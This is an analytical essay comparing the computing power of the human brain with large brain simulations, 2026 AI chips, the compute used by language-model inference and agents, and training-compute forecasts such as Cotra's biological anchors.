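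The reported synapse count may be too high. Lu and colleagues list an average of 1,000 inputs per neuron in the cortex and 100 in the cerebellum, which implies 2.4 × 10^13 synapses in the whole brain, half of the 4.8 × 10^13 they report. They may have counted each connection twice, once for each of two receptor types. If so, a model with 2 × 10^14 connections would need about 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, twice the figure in the table.

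### Why the arithmetic units wait

To process a synaptic event, a program looks up the synapse's target neuron and its strength, or weight, then adds the weight to that neuron's total. Fetching the data takes much longer than the addition. Each Fudan GPU can read at most 10^12 bytes a second from its memory, so it could do nine FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte. If a synapse's target and weight take up eight bytes, the GPU could do 72 FLOPs while it reads them, but the addition requires only one.

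Even this assumes that the data arrive in an orderly stream. A neuron's targets are scattered through memory, and memory chips deliver data in blocks, so a program that needs one number from a block wastes the rest of the transfer. Two processors may also need to update the same neuron at the same time, and one then has to wait.

Spikes also have to travel between processors, and ordinary supercomputers are badly suited to this because the messages are so short. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the largest simulation so far, modeled 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of China's LineShine supercomputer, each a separate computer with two processors. The average message between processes was 357 bytes long, whereas network links usually need packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to approach full speed. Sent separately, such messages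 would use about 4% of a link's capacity. CerebroSim therefore bundles messages that are going the same way. Because spikes take time to travel along axons, it can also send them before they are needed, while the processors do other calculations.

With these improvements, the program sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 1.1% of the nodes' peak of 2.2 × 10^18. Such a low percentage is normal for a program whose speed depends on memory access. *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (Ma, 2026) reports that LineShine reaches 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s on the Linpack test, which uses large, regular tables of numbers, but only 2.2 × 10^16 on the HPCG test, which uses more scattered data.

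The sustained speed is about six times the formula's 3.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s for Izhikevich neurons with learning at 1 Hz, but that doesn't mean LineShine ran a brain in real time. Feng and colleagues don't say how long a period they simulated or what time step they used, so we can't calculate the slowdown. Spikes in their model took 76 steps on average to reach their targets, which suggests steps of around 0.1 milliseconds. Steps that short require ten times as many neuron updates as 1-millisecond steps.

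A simulation also needs memory to store the synapses. The whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory, so IBM's projection of 4 petabytes was not far off. Feng and colleagues developed a way to recreate a neuron's synapses from a random seed whenever it fires, instead of storing them. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. The method saves memory by doing more arithmetic, for which the machine has spare capacity. But it works only if the synapses never change, so a model that learns would still have to store its weights.

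Extra hardware can't always make up for the time processors spend waiting for messages. When Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain, going from 2,304 to 9,216 nodes gave 93% of the ideal speed-up. At 18,432 nodes this fell to 71%, because the processors finished their calculations before the messages arrived. The requirements in the table are based on the assumption that speed rises in proportion to FLOP/s, so they are probably too low for machines built in the same way.

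Chips that keep their memory next to the processing cores run small networks much faster. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) simulated the neurons under one square millimetre of cortex, about 77,000 cells with 300 million synapses, in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Four Graphcore chips ran the model 22.7 times faster than real time. Updating the neurons took the smallest share of the running time. With eight chips, the model ran at most 15.6 times faster than real time, so doubling the available FLOP/s made the simulation slower.

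Their chips used 13 nanojoules per synaptic event. At that rate, 2 × 10^14 events a second would take 2.6 megawatts, about 130,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Still, 13 nanojoules is a large improvement on the 601 that Schöfmann and colleagues list for a 2019 simulation of the same network, though the two measurements don't cover exactly the same equipment.

Memory and communication don't keep up with the arithmetic on any of these machines, so measured running times are a better guide than the formula to whether a particular supercomputer could run a brain model. This doesn't show that the formula counts too few operations.

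### Mouse neurons with branches

In November 2025, the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex by Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues, including a team from the Allen Institute. It has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Each neuron is modeled as a tree of many compartments, each with its own voltage and ion flows (Allen Institute, *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*). Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer (Liarokapis, 2025, *Simulation of How Brain Works*).

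The team used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, with a combined peak of about 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and estimated that the program sustained 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 1.5% of the peak. Multiplying the peak by the slowdown gives 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s to run a mouse cortex in real time. Scaling that up to 2 × 10^14 synapses gives 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s.

The sustained speed is better for comparison with the earlier estimates of dendritic computation because it excludes most of the time spent waiting. Over 32 seconds, the program performed 2.3 × 10^17 FLOPs, or 2.6 × 10^10 per neuron for each simulated second. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about 400 times less than Carlsmith's very rough estimate of 10^24 FLOP/s for a detailed electrical simulation.

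Simulating a neuron's branches directly, at least at the Fugaku model's level of detail, takes about as much arithmetic as the seven-layer network that imitated a rat cell, which needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. Branch-ELM, a smaller network later fitted to the same rat cell, needs about 1/700 as much arithmetic as the Fugaku model.

### Activity without skill

All these runs measure the computing resources needed to run a given model. There is little evidence so far on whether the model could do what a brain does. CRN's *IBM Simulates A Cat's Brain* noted in 2009 that IBM's simulation could not reproduce an animal's behaviour. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that the mouse simulation shows what is technically feasible, and that making such models realistic will take far more experimental data.

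Feng and colleagues compare firing patterns in healthy and epileptic versions of CerebroSim. The model draws its synaptic weights at random from normal distributions, so it contains nothing that a person has learned. Random weights are good enough for measuring running time, since adding a random weight takes as long as adding a learned one if the neurons fire at similar rates. But a simulation with random weights can't test whether leaky integrate-and-fire neurons are adequate for writing code or playing the violin.

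The Fudan team came closer to testing its simulation on a task. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022), one of the authors lay in a brain scanner and rated how pleasant 30 pictures were. The team used the scans, not the pictures, to work out what input to give the model's visual area, then let the activity spread through the rest of the network. A linear formula, fitted to the real brain's activity, converted the simulated activity into ratings, which correlated at 0.575 with the author's actual ratings.

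This shows that the simulated network preserved some information about the ratings. But the real brain had already processed the pictures, and the formula that produced the ratings was outside the model. The match with the scans was also uneven, with an average correlation of 0.98 in the visual area that received the input and 0.53 across the brain. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no learning or signal delays and too few synapses per neuron.

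### The worm again

Computing power does not seem to be the main obstacle to reproducing behaviour. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had faithfully simulated the worm *C. elegans*, even though its wiring had been completely mapped. Hodgkin-Huxley models of all 302 of its neurons would need about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, far less than an ordinary laptop provides. Even if each neuron needed as much peak speed as a mouse neuron did on Fugaku, the worm would take 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about what IBM's machine had in 2009.

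A map of connections shows which cells are linked, but not how strongly each synapse acts or how each cell responds to its inputs. That information has to come from recordings and experiments. Feng and colleagues name this lack of data as a key challenge for simulating the human brain, which has about 10^14 synaptic strengths to determine.

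## How does the estimate compare with AI chips and with running AI models?

A single leading AI chip of late 2026 has a higher peak speed than the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain, although simulating a brain takes a supercomputer. Running a large language model for one user can take less than 10^13 FLOP/s, the low end of the usual estimates for the brain. A chip with enough FLOP/s would still have memory for only a small fraction of the brain's synapses.

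### Chips in late 2026

When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, a V100 chip could perform 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. Reaching 10^15 FLOP/s therefore took ten chips, costing about $100,000, and reaching 10^17 FLOP/s took a thousand chips.

The next table gives peak speeds for three newer chips. The figures for the Rubin, Nvidia's newest, come from Nvidia's *Vera Rubin NVL72*, and those for Google's Ironwood come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, supplies the power and price of the B300 and Ironwood. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit ones. Epoch AI rates the B300 as equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the table lists its speeds as about 2.5 times the H100's.

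| Chip | 8-bit (FLOP/s) | 16-bit (FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 1.75 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^15 | 288 | 19.2 | 2,500, with data centre | $55,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 5 × 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 288 | 8 | 1,400 | $43,000 |
| Google Ironwood | 4.6 × 10^15 | 2.3 × 10^15 | 206 | 7.4 | 960 | $12,000 |

With 8-bit numbers, 10^15 FLOP/s is 6% of a Rubin's peak and about a fifth of a B300's or an Ironwood's. Reaching 10^17 FLOP/s takes six Rubins, 20 B300s or 22 Ironwoods, and 10^13 FLOP/s is less than 1% of the peak of any of the three chips.

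Epoch rates Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.77 of an H100, or roughly 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, which is still close to Carlsmith's central figure. It lists the chip at 700 watts and $20,000. Huawei has since released a successor, the Ascend 950.

Google has also announced an eighth generation of its chips. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists 4-bit speeds of 1.26 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the training chip and 1.01 × 10^16 for the chip for running trained models, but gives no 8-bit speeds. XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8* inferred an 8-bit speed of about 10^16 for the chip that runs models from Google's rating of a large group of them, which would make it no faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still marks both chips as "coming soon", so customers can't rent them yet.

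All the speeds in the table are dense, meaning that the chip carries out every multiplication. Makers also advertise sparse speeds, which assume that the chip can skip some multiplications by zero. The 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s that Shiller lists for the B200 at 16 bits seems to be a sparse speed, because Epoch's rating implies a dense speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

The Rubin is more than four times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, while the older B300 and Ironwood are only twice as fast. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, Nvidia doubled the width of the Rubin's arithmetic units only for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, because it expects most AI work to move to those formats. Reaching 10^17 FLOP/s takes six Rubins if Carlsmith is right that 8 bits are enough for synapses, or 25 if a brain model needs 16 bits.

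### Price and power

The prices in the table aren't all directly comparable. The Rubin figure is Morgan Stanley's estimate of the price for large buyers, as reported by Tom's Hardware. The same estimate puts a rack of 72 Rubins at $7.8 million, or $108,000 per chip including the rest of the rack. For Ironwood, Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates what Google pays its manufacturing partner, which could be from $9,800 to $14,700. An outside buyer would probably pay more.

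The chips alone for 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision cost $100,000 with V100s and about $14,000 with Rubins. At 8-bit precision, they cost about $3,000. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025, counting a 16-bit operation as twice as much work as an 8-bit one.

Nvidia expects a 100-megawatt data centre to hold 40,000 Rubins, which is 2,500 watts per chip including cooling and everything else. At peak speed with 8-bit numbers, that is

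1.75 × 10^16 FLOP/s / 2,500 W = 7 × 10^12 FLOPs per joule.

At this efficiency, a data centre of Rubin chips would need 143 watts to supply 10^15 FLOP/s, about seven times the brain's 20 watts. With 20 watts, it could supply 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If the brain's tasks need no more than that, which is possible on the lower estimates, chips already do the arithmetic as efficiently as the brain. The calculation assumes that the chip never waits for data, so it leaves out most of what made the supercomputer simulations so inefficient.

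### Room for the synapses

At one byte each, 10^14 synaptic strengths take up 100 terabytes. A Rubin has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so the number of chips needed is

100,000 GB / 288 GB ≈ 348.

Nvidia sells Rubins in racks of 72, so this would take five racks, which would cost about $39 million. The 348 chips would together peak at 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about 6,000 times Carlsmith's central figure, and would use 870 kilowatts. Storing 10^14 synapses on Ironwoods would take 485 chips. Both chip counts double with 2 × 10^14 synapses, the number that fits the direct counts best.

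One byte per synapse is a convenient assumption, and the number of chips depends heavily on it. If each synapse has only two possible strengths, one bit is enough, and the strengths of 10^14 synapses fit into 44 Rubins. But a program also has to store which neuron each synapse leads to. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, or 5 bytes in practice. Together with one byte for the strength, that makes 6 bytes per synapse, or 600 terabytes on 2,084 chips, with most of the memory holding addresses.

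Programmers can shrink the addresses, for example by using the fact that most connections are short. An artificial neural network doesn't need addresses, because its weights are stored in regular tables where each weight's position shows what it connects.

Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich, whose neuron model appears throughout these estimates, simulated a network too large to store in the memory he had. The synaptic weights alone would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so his program rebuilt the network's anatomy at every time step. Today those weights would fill the memory of about 35,000 Rubin chips, nearly all the chips in a 100-megawatt data centre.

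Chips have so little memory for their speed because their designers build them for a different kind of work. A Rubin can read all its memory 67 times a second, whereas a synapse receives about one spike a second or fewer. If 10^14 synapses each receive one spike a second, and each spike requires fetching one byte, the model must fetch 100 terabytes a second. Six Rubins have enough bandwidth for that if the data arrive in order. A brain model would therefore need about 60 times as many chips for storage as for data transfer.

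Slower and cheaper memory might therefore be good enough for much of the brain. Each Rubin rack can have another 54 terabytes attached to its ordinary processors. With that memory, 100 terabytes could fit in two racks instead of five. Google (2025) reports that 9,216 Ironwood chips share 1.77 petabytes of memory, which any of them can address directly. That is enough for 17 sets of 10^14 one-byte synapses.

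An ordinary chip keeps memory and processor apart and spends much of its energy moving data between them. Riaz explains in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* that in a brain, the strength of a synapse is both the stored value and part of the mechanism that processes the signal, so nothing has to be fetched.

The next table shows how many brains a 100-megawatt data centre is equivalent to by several measures. The speed is for 8-bit numbers, and the memory and bandwidth rows assume 10^14 synapses, one byte per synapse and a firing rate of 1 Hz.

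| Yardstick | One brain | Data centre with 40,000 Rubins | Number of brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, low estimate | 10^13 FLOP/s | 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 70 million |
| Speed, central estimate | 10^15 FLOP/s | 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 700,000 |
| Speed, high estimate | 10^17 FLOP/s | 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 7,000 |
| Power | 20 W | 100 MW | 5 million |
| Memory bandwidth | 100 TB/s | 800,000 TB/s | 8,000 |
| Memory | 100 TB | 12,000 TB | 120 |

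The data centre matches about 6,000 times fewer brains on memory than it does on speed, using Carlsmith's central estimate for speed. The memory row is for a synapse-by-synapse model, so it deserves less weight if a different program could do the brain's tasks with fewer stored numbers. Byrnes, for example, thinks the cortex holds no more than 100 gigabytes of information, which would fit on one Rubin.

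### The computation behind one token

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of the model's learned weights, called parameters, takes one multiplication and one addition per token, so processing a token takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter.

Most large models are now mixtures of experts, which means that they divide many of their parameters into groups and use only a few of the groups for each token. Only the active parameters count towards the FLOPs. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. It is no longer Moonshot's newest model, but Nvidia still uses it to show how fast its racks are. One token takes

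2 × 3.2 × 10^10 = 6.4 × 10^10 FLOPs.

At 50 tokens a second, the model needs 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about a third of the lowest usual estimate for the brain. A model with 50 billion active parameters would need 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s at the same speed.

This count leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares the current token with every earlier one and draws information from those that seem relevant. Kimi K2.5 does this in 61 layers, each with 64 separate "heads". For each earlier token, a head compares two lists of 192 numbers and then adds a weighted list of 128 numbers to its result. At 2 FLOPs per number, this comes to

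61 × 64 × 2 × (192 + 128) ≈ 2.5 × 10^6 FLOPs per earlier token.

Attention adds a negligible amount of computation in a short exchange, but beyond about 26,000 earlier tokens it requires more than the rest of the model.

| Earlier tokens | Parameters (FLOPs) | Attention (FLOPs) | Total per token (FLOPs) | At 50 tokens per second (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.4 × 10^10 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 6.6 × 10^10 | 3.3 × 10^12 |
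| 32,000 | 6.4 × 10^10 | 8.0 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 7.2 × 10^12 |
| 128,000 | 6.4 × 10^10 | 3.2 × 10^11 | 3.8 × 10^11 | 1.9 × 10^13 |

The last row uses the context length that Nvidia assumes for Kimi K2.5 in one of its projections. At that length, the usual rule of 2 FLOPs per active parameter gives only a sixth of the total, and the model's compute rises into the low end of the brain's range. It is still about a fiftieth of 10^15 FLOP/s.

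### How busy the chip is

Anyone who divides a chip's peak speed by these totals will overestimate how many users it can serve. Suppose a group of Rubins runs Kimi K2.5 for one person. For every token, the chips have to read 32 billion active parameters from memory, or 32 gigabytes at one byte each. With 19.2 terabytes a second per chip, each Rubin's share of the bandwidth supports 600 tokens a second, and the arithmetic for these, leaving out attention, is

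600 × 6.4 × 10^10 = 3.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s,

or 0.2% of the chip's peak. The model's trillion parameters need at least four Rubins, but the percentage stays the same however many chips share the work.

Companies get around this by serving many people at once. When a parameter arrives from memory, the chip uses it for every conversation that needs it. A Rubin can do about 900 8-bit FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte, so it has to use each parameter for about 450 tokens per read before arithmetic becomes the limit. In Kimi K2.5, each token uses only 3.2% of the parameters. If tokens spread evenly over the experts, the chips would have to process about 14,000 tokens together to reach that limit.

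Google's latest chips reflect the same constraint. The eighth-generation chip for running models has a lower peak speed than the one for training, but a third more memory and bandwidth. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a talk in which Google said that running models needs more memory per unit of arithmetic, and that a chip's total output falls as it answers each user faster.

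Prices also follow peak speed only loosely. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7 Ironwood* gives the cost of serving a million tokens at 100 tokens a second per user as $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300. Epoch rates the B200 and B300 at the same peak speed, and Ironwood as slightly slower.

### A book and a working day

FLOP/s figures don't measure how long a task takes, which differs between models and people. For example, a 75,000-word book is about 100,000 tokens. To process it, Kimi K2.5 needs 6.4 × 10^15 FLOPs for its parameters and 1.25 × 10^16 for attention, since the average token has 50,000 others before it, for a total of 1.9 × 10^16 FLOPs.

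A person who reads 250 words a minute takes five hours to read the book. At 10^15 FLOP/s, that is 1.8 × 10^19 FLOPs, nearly a thousand times as many as the model uses. Even at 10^13 FLOP/s, the person uses about ten times as many. However, the person and the model may extract different information from the book, and the person's brain uses much of its capacity for things other than reading, such as maintaining posture and processing sound.

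Longer jobs narrow the gap. Eight hours at 10^15 FLOP/s comes to

28,800 s × 10^15 = 2.9 × 10^19 FLOPs.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. If Kimi K2.5 worked as an agent for eight hours and wrote 50 tokens a second, it would produce 1.4 million tokens. With 128,000 earlier tokens in its context throughout, this would take 5.5 × 10^17 FLOPs, about a fiftieth of the brain's total.

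But agents usually process far more tokens than they generate, because their input includes files, search results and error messages. If this agent processed ten new input tokens for every token it generated, its total would rise to 6 × 10^18 FLOPs, about a fifth of the brain's total at Carlsmith's central estimate.

| Eight hours of work | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | 2.9 × 10^17 |
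| Agent that only writes | 5.5 × 10^17 |
| Agent that reads ten tokens for each one it writes | 6 × 10^18 |
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.9 × 10^19 |
| Brain at 10^17 FLOP/s | 2.9 × 10^21 |

These agents are hypothetical, and real ones differ widely in how many tokens they use. Nvidia says only that agents use up to 15 times as many as traditional AI applications. The central estimate for a person doing an eight-hour job is 2.9 × 10^19 FLOPs. To match that, an agent would need about 75 million tokens with a context of 128,000, or about 430 million with a context of 1,000. An agent that finishes the job with fewer tokens has used less computation than the central estimate gives for the person.

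Treating every token on a bill as new could overstate the computation many times over. An agent that makes 200 calls to a model, each with 100,000 tokens of context, appears to use 20 million tokens. Most of that text is the same from one call to the next, and the software running the model normally stores the intermediate results for it, so the chips process each passage once and repeat only the attention to it in later calls.

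None of these totals include the training of the model, or the years a person spent learning to do the job.

### What a match or a failure shows

If a model does a task as well as people do, then the FLOP/s it uses are enough for that task. Carlsmith makes the same kind of claim about the whole brain, but the claim about a model is better supported because anyone can run the model and check. Success on one task doesn't show that the same FLOP/s are enough for others. As of late 2026, the best models can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but they still make mistakes on visual questions that most people find easy. The leading companies generally don't disclose how many active parameters these models have, so outsiders can't tell how many FLOP/s the successes took.

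Failures are harder to interpret. When a model can't do something that people can, the task may need more computation than the model uses, or the model may never have learned the task during training.

A single chip has been able to reach about 10^15 FLOP/s since the H100 went on sale in 2022, but no program that runs on one chip can do everything a person can. This is only weak evidence that 10^15 FLOP/s is too low an estimate for the brain, because Carlsmith's estimate assumes the right software and enough memory. An H100 doesn't have enough memory to store 10^14 synapses, and nobody has yet written software that can match a person without storing that many.

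### Parameters and synapses

People often compare a model's parameters with a brain's synapses, since both are adjustable strengths of connections. The formula for the brain can even be applied to a model. Kimi K2.5 has 10^12 parameters, so S = 10^12. At 50 tokens a second it uses 3.2% of them 50 times a second, which means that the average parameter comes into use 1.6 times a second. Each use takes 2 FLOPs:

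10^12 × 1.6 Hz × 2 FLOPs = 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

The model's rate of 1.6 Hz is close to plausible firing rates for the brain, and 2 FLOPs is close to the simplest values of c. Nearly all of the difference between the model's total and the brain's synaptic total therefore comes from S, since the brain has about 200 times as many synapses as the model has parameters. The similar rates are a coincidence, because the same model running at 500 tokens a second would have a rate of 16 Hz.

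The comparison is flawed in other ways too. A brain may need many copies of a circuit, like the edge detectors in Byrnes's example, whereas a model applies the same parameters to every token in its context. Synapses also keep changing while a person works. A model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, and anything it learns during a task is stored only in its context.

The same parameters can also serve many conversations at once. Shiller, who asks how many AI systems might deserve moral consideration, gives the example of one model on one group of chips that talks to people as a hundred virtual friends. A hundred human friends would have a hundred sets of synapses. The chips hold one system if we count stored connections, but a hundred if we count conversations. Shiller considers counting basic operations instead, which avoids deciding where one system ends and another begins.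 But he warns that the result would depend heavily on how busy the chips are, and that we would still need some idea of what a given number of operations means.

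## How have AI forecasts used the estimate?

Moravec and Kurzweil used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when ordinary computers would match the brain's speed, though both accepted that the computers would also need the right software. Newer forecasters use the estimate to guess how much computation it would take to train a system as capable as a person. Training a system takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOPs to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

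### A lifetime of learning

People also learn before they can do skilled work, so the brain's FLOP/s multiplied by its learning time gives a total to compare with an AI training run. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, supposes that an intelligent person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. At Carlsmith's central estimate, that comes to

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOPs.

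Any error in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes the total by the same factor. The length of childhood matters much less, since ending the count at age 18 would lower the total by less than half.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. The table shows this figure divided by the lifetime total for several estimates of the brain's computing power.

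| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | One lifetime (FLOPs) | Lifetimes in Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 0.0005 |

Training runs have exceeded the whole usual range since February 2025, when Grok-3 became the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOPs, though not all do so by much. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relays Anthropic's statement that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOPs, and often considerably less. A commenter points out that the statement covers most of the year's models, so the largest may have used more.

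Training a model with as much computation as a human lifetime doesn't necessarily give it the same amount of experience. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOPs to train, a tenth of a lifetime's computation at the central estimate. But it processed 300 billion tokens, which Cotra estimates would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. Training on far more words made up for the model doing far less computation per word than a brain does.

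### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra wanted to know when companies could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated the computation needed for training in six ways, which she called biological anchors, and gave each a probability of being roughly right for the methods of 2020. The last column shows how much each estimate would rise if the human brain figure were ten times higher.

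| Anchor | Median (FLOPs) | Probability | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 10 times |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 63 times |
| Human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 10 times |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 63 times |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 63 times |
| All of evolution | 10^41 | 10% | None |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough.

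Cotra started the lifetime anchor at 10^24 FLOPs and raised it about a thousandfold, mainly because AI models need far more experience than people do. She then ruled out totals that companies had already reached without producing transformative AI, which moved the median from 10^27 to 10^28.

The three neural network anchors start from a model that uses 10^16 FLOP/s when it works at human speed. This is ten times her central brain figure, to allow for designs less efficient than the brain's. She used the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks to estimate that the model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. She also reasoned that a parameter might be used about as often as a synapse receives a spike. She assumed that the number of training examples grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8.

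Her "horizon length" is roughly how long the model has to work before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. It might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a business. Her medium horizon has a median of 8.8 hours, or 3.2 × 10^4 seconds. Her total then implies about 10^14 examples:

10^16 FLOP/s × 3.2 × 10^4 s × 10^14 = 3.2 × 10^34 FLOPs.

The genome anchor also uses a model of 10^16 FLOP/s and a long horizon, but the model has only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome.

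The evolution anchor is based mostly on the nervous systems of simple animals rather than on human brains. Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor resembled a tiny worm whose nervous system performed 10^4 FLOP/s, that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time, and that they evolved for 10^16 seconds. The worm figure is close to one FLOP per synapse per second, since *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses. Assuming more FLOP per synaptic event would therefore raise this anchor too, but assuming more synapses in the human brain would not.

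Cotra combined these totals with forecasts of prices, spending and better algorithms to estimate a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

### How far a tenfold error moves the date

In Cotra's neural network anchors, raising the estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold also raises the model's FLOP/s and parameter count tenfold. A model with ten times the parameters needs 10^0.8 ≈ 6.3 times as many training examples, so training takes about 63 times as much computation. Cotra rounds this to about a hundredfold.

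If available compute multiplies by g each year, a requirement M times larger delays the date by log M / log g years. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The other two rates in the table are for "effective" compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms. Cotra's inputs implied the lower one, and the higher one comes from a later check of those inputs.

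| Growth per year | Delay, lifetime or genome anchor (years) | Delay, neural network anchors (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 5 times | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 10.7 times | 1.0 | 1.7 |

If compute grows fivefold a year, raising the brain estimate from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s delays the forecast date by about 6 years under the lifetime anchor and 10 under the neural network anchors. That is a modest shift for a ten-thousandfold disagreement, but it depends on growth continuing. If spending stopped growing and only chips improved, with performance per dollar doubling every 1.7 years, a tenfold error in the estimate would shift the date by 5.6 years under the lifetime anchor and about 10 under the others.

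Cotra's largest source of uncertainty within the neural network anchors was the horizon length. Changing it from short to long raises the median from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOPs, about as much as changing the brain figure from 10^13 to 10^17.

### A brain of 10^20 FLOP/s

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, object that all of Cotra's anchors depend on the narrow assumption that each synaptic event takes a single FLOP. They estimate the brain's computing power at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, about five orders of magnitude above her central figure.

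Three of the five orders of magnitude come from the complexity of neurons. They cite Beniaguev and colleagues' seven-layer network, which needed about a thousand artificial units to imitate one neuron. They also argue that a synapse would not need hundreds of proteins if a single number could describe it. The other two come from how often neurons compute. A neuron fires about once a second but could fire about 100 times, so they reason that it performs 100 computations a second, most of which don't produce a spike. Counting only the spikes, they say, is like estimating the size of a computer file by counting only its 1s.

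The timing argument doesn't justify multiplying the whole estimate by 100, because a neuron fires as a whole rather than separately at each of its thousands of synapses. The formula's neuron term already includes the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, at 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for Izhikevich neurons.

Their argument about complexity is stronger, but the evidence for it has weakened since 2023. The smaller networks that Spieler and colleagues fitted to the same simulated cell imply roughly 10^17 to 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Those totals already include an update every millisecond, so multiplying them by another 100 would count the same computation twice. Cotra also didn't assume one FLOP per event. She used a wide distribution centred on 10^15 FLOP/s and drew on Carlsmith's work, which allows up to 100 FLOP per event.

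Even 10^21 FLOP/s would not necessarily delay training for long. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the lifetime anchor is probably the right one, which gives 10^30 FLOPs, or 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach that level less than five years after Grok 4. They are more pessimistic about the cost of running the system, giving only a 16% chance that it falls below $25 an hour in time for transformative AI by 2043. They multiply ten such estimates, including the chances of avoiding wars and regulation that would derail progress, to get an overall probability of 0.4%.

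### One lifetime or many

Steven Byrnes also thinks a lifetime of learning is the right comparison for a training run. In his analogy, the genome corresponds to the code that programmers write, and learning after birth corresponds to training. Evolution would then correspond to the research that produced the code.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders support this view by arguing that the genome holds only billions of bits, too few to usefully store the results of vastly more computation than one brain performs. But the genome's size limits only how much information evolution could pass on. Finding that information could still have taken far more computation, because even a short program can take a very long search to find.

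Cotra thought the lifetime anchor unlikely for two main reasons. First, AI systems had needed much more experience than people. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft, needed about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Second, the anchor implied a substantial chance that companies could already have trained transformative AI, or could have done so for $30 million to $1 billion. Nobody had, which she took as strong evidence against the anchor.

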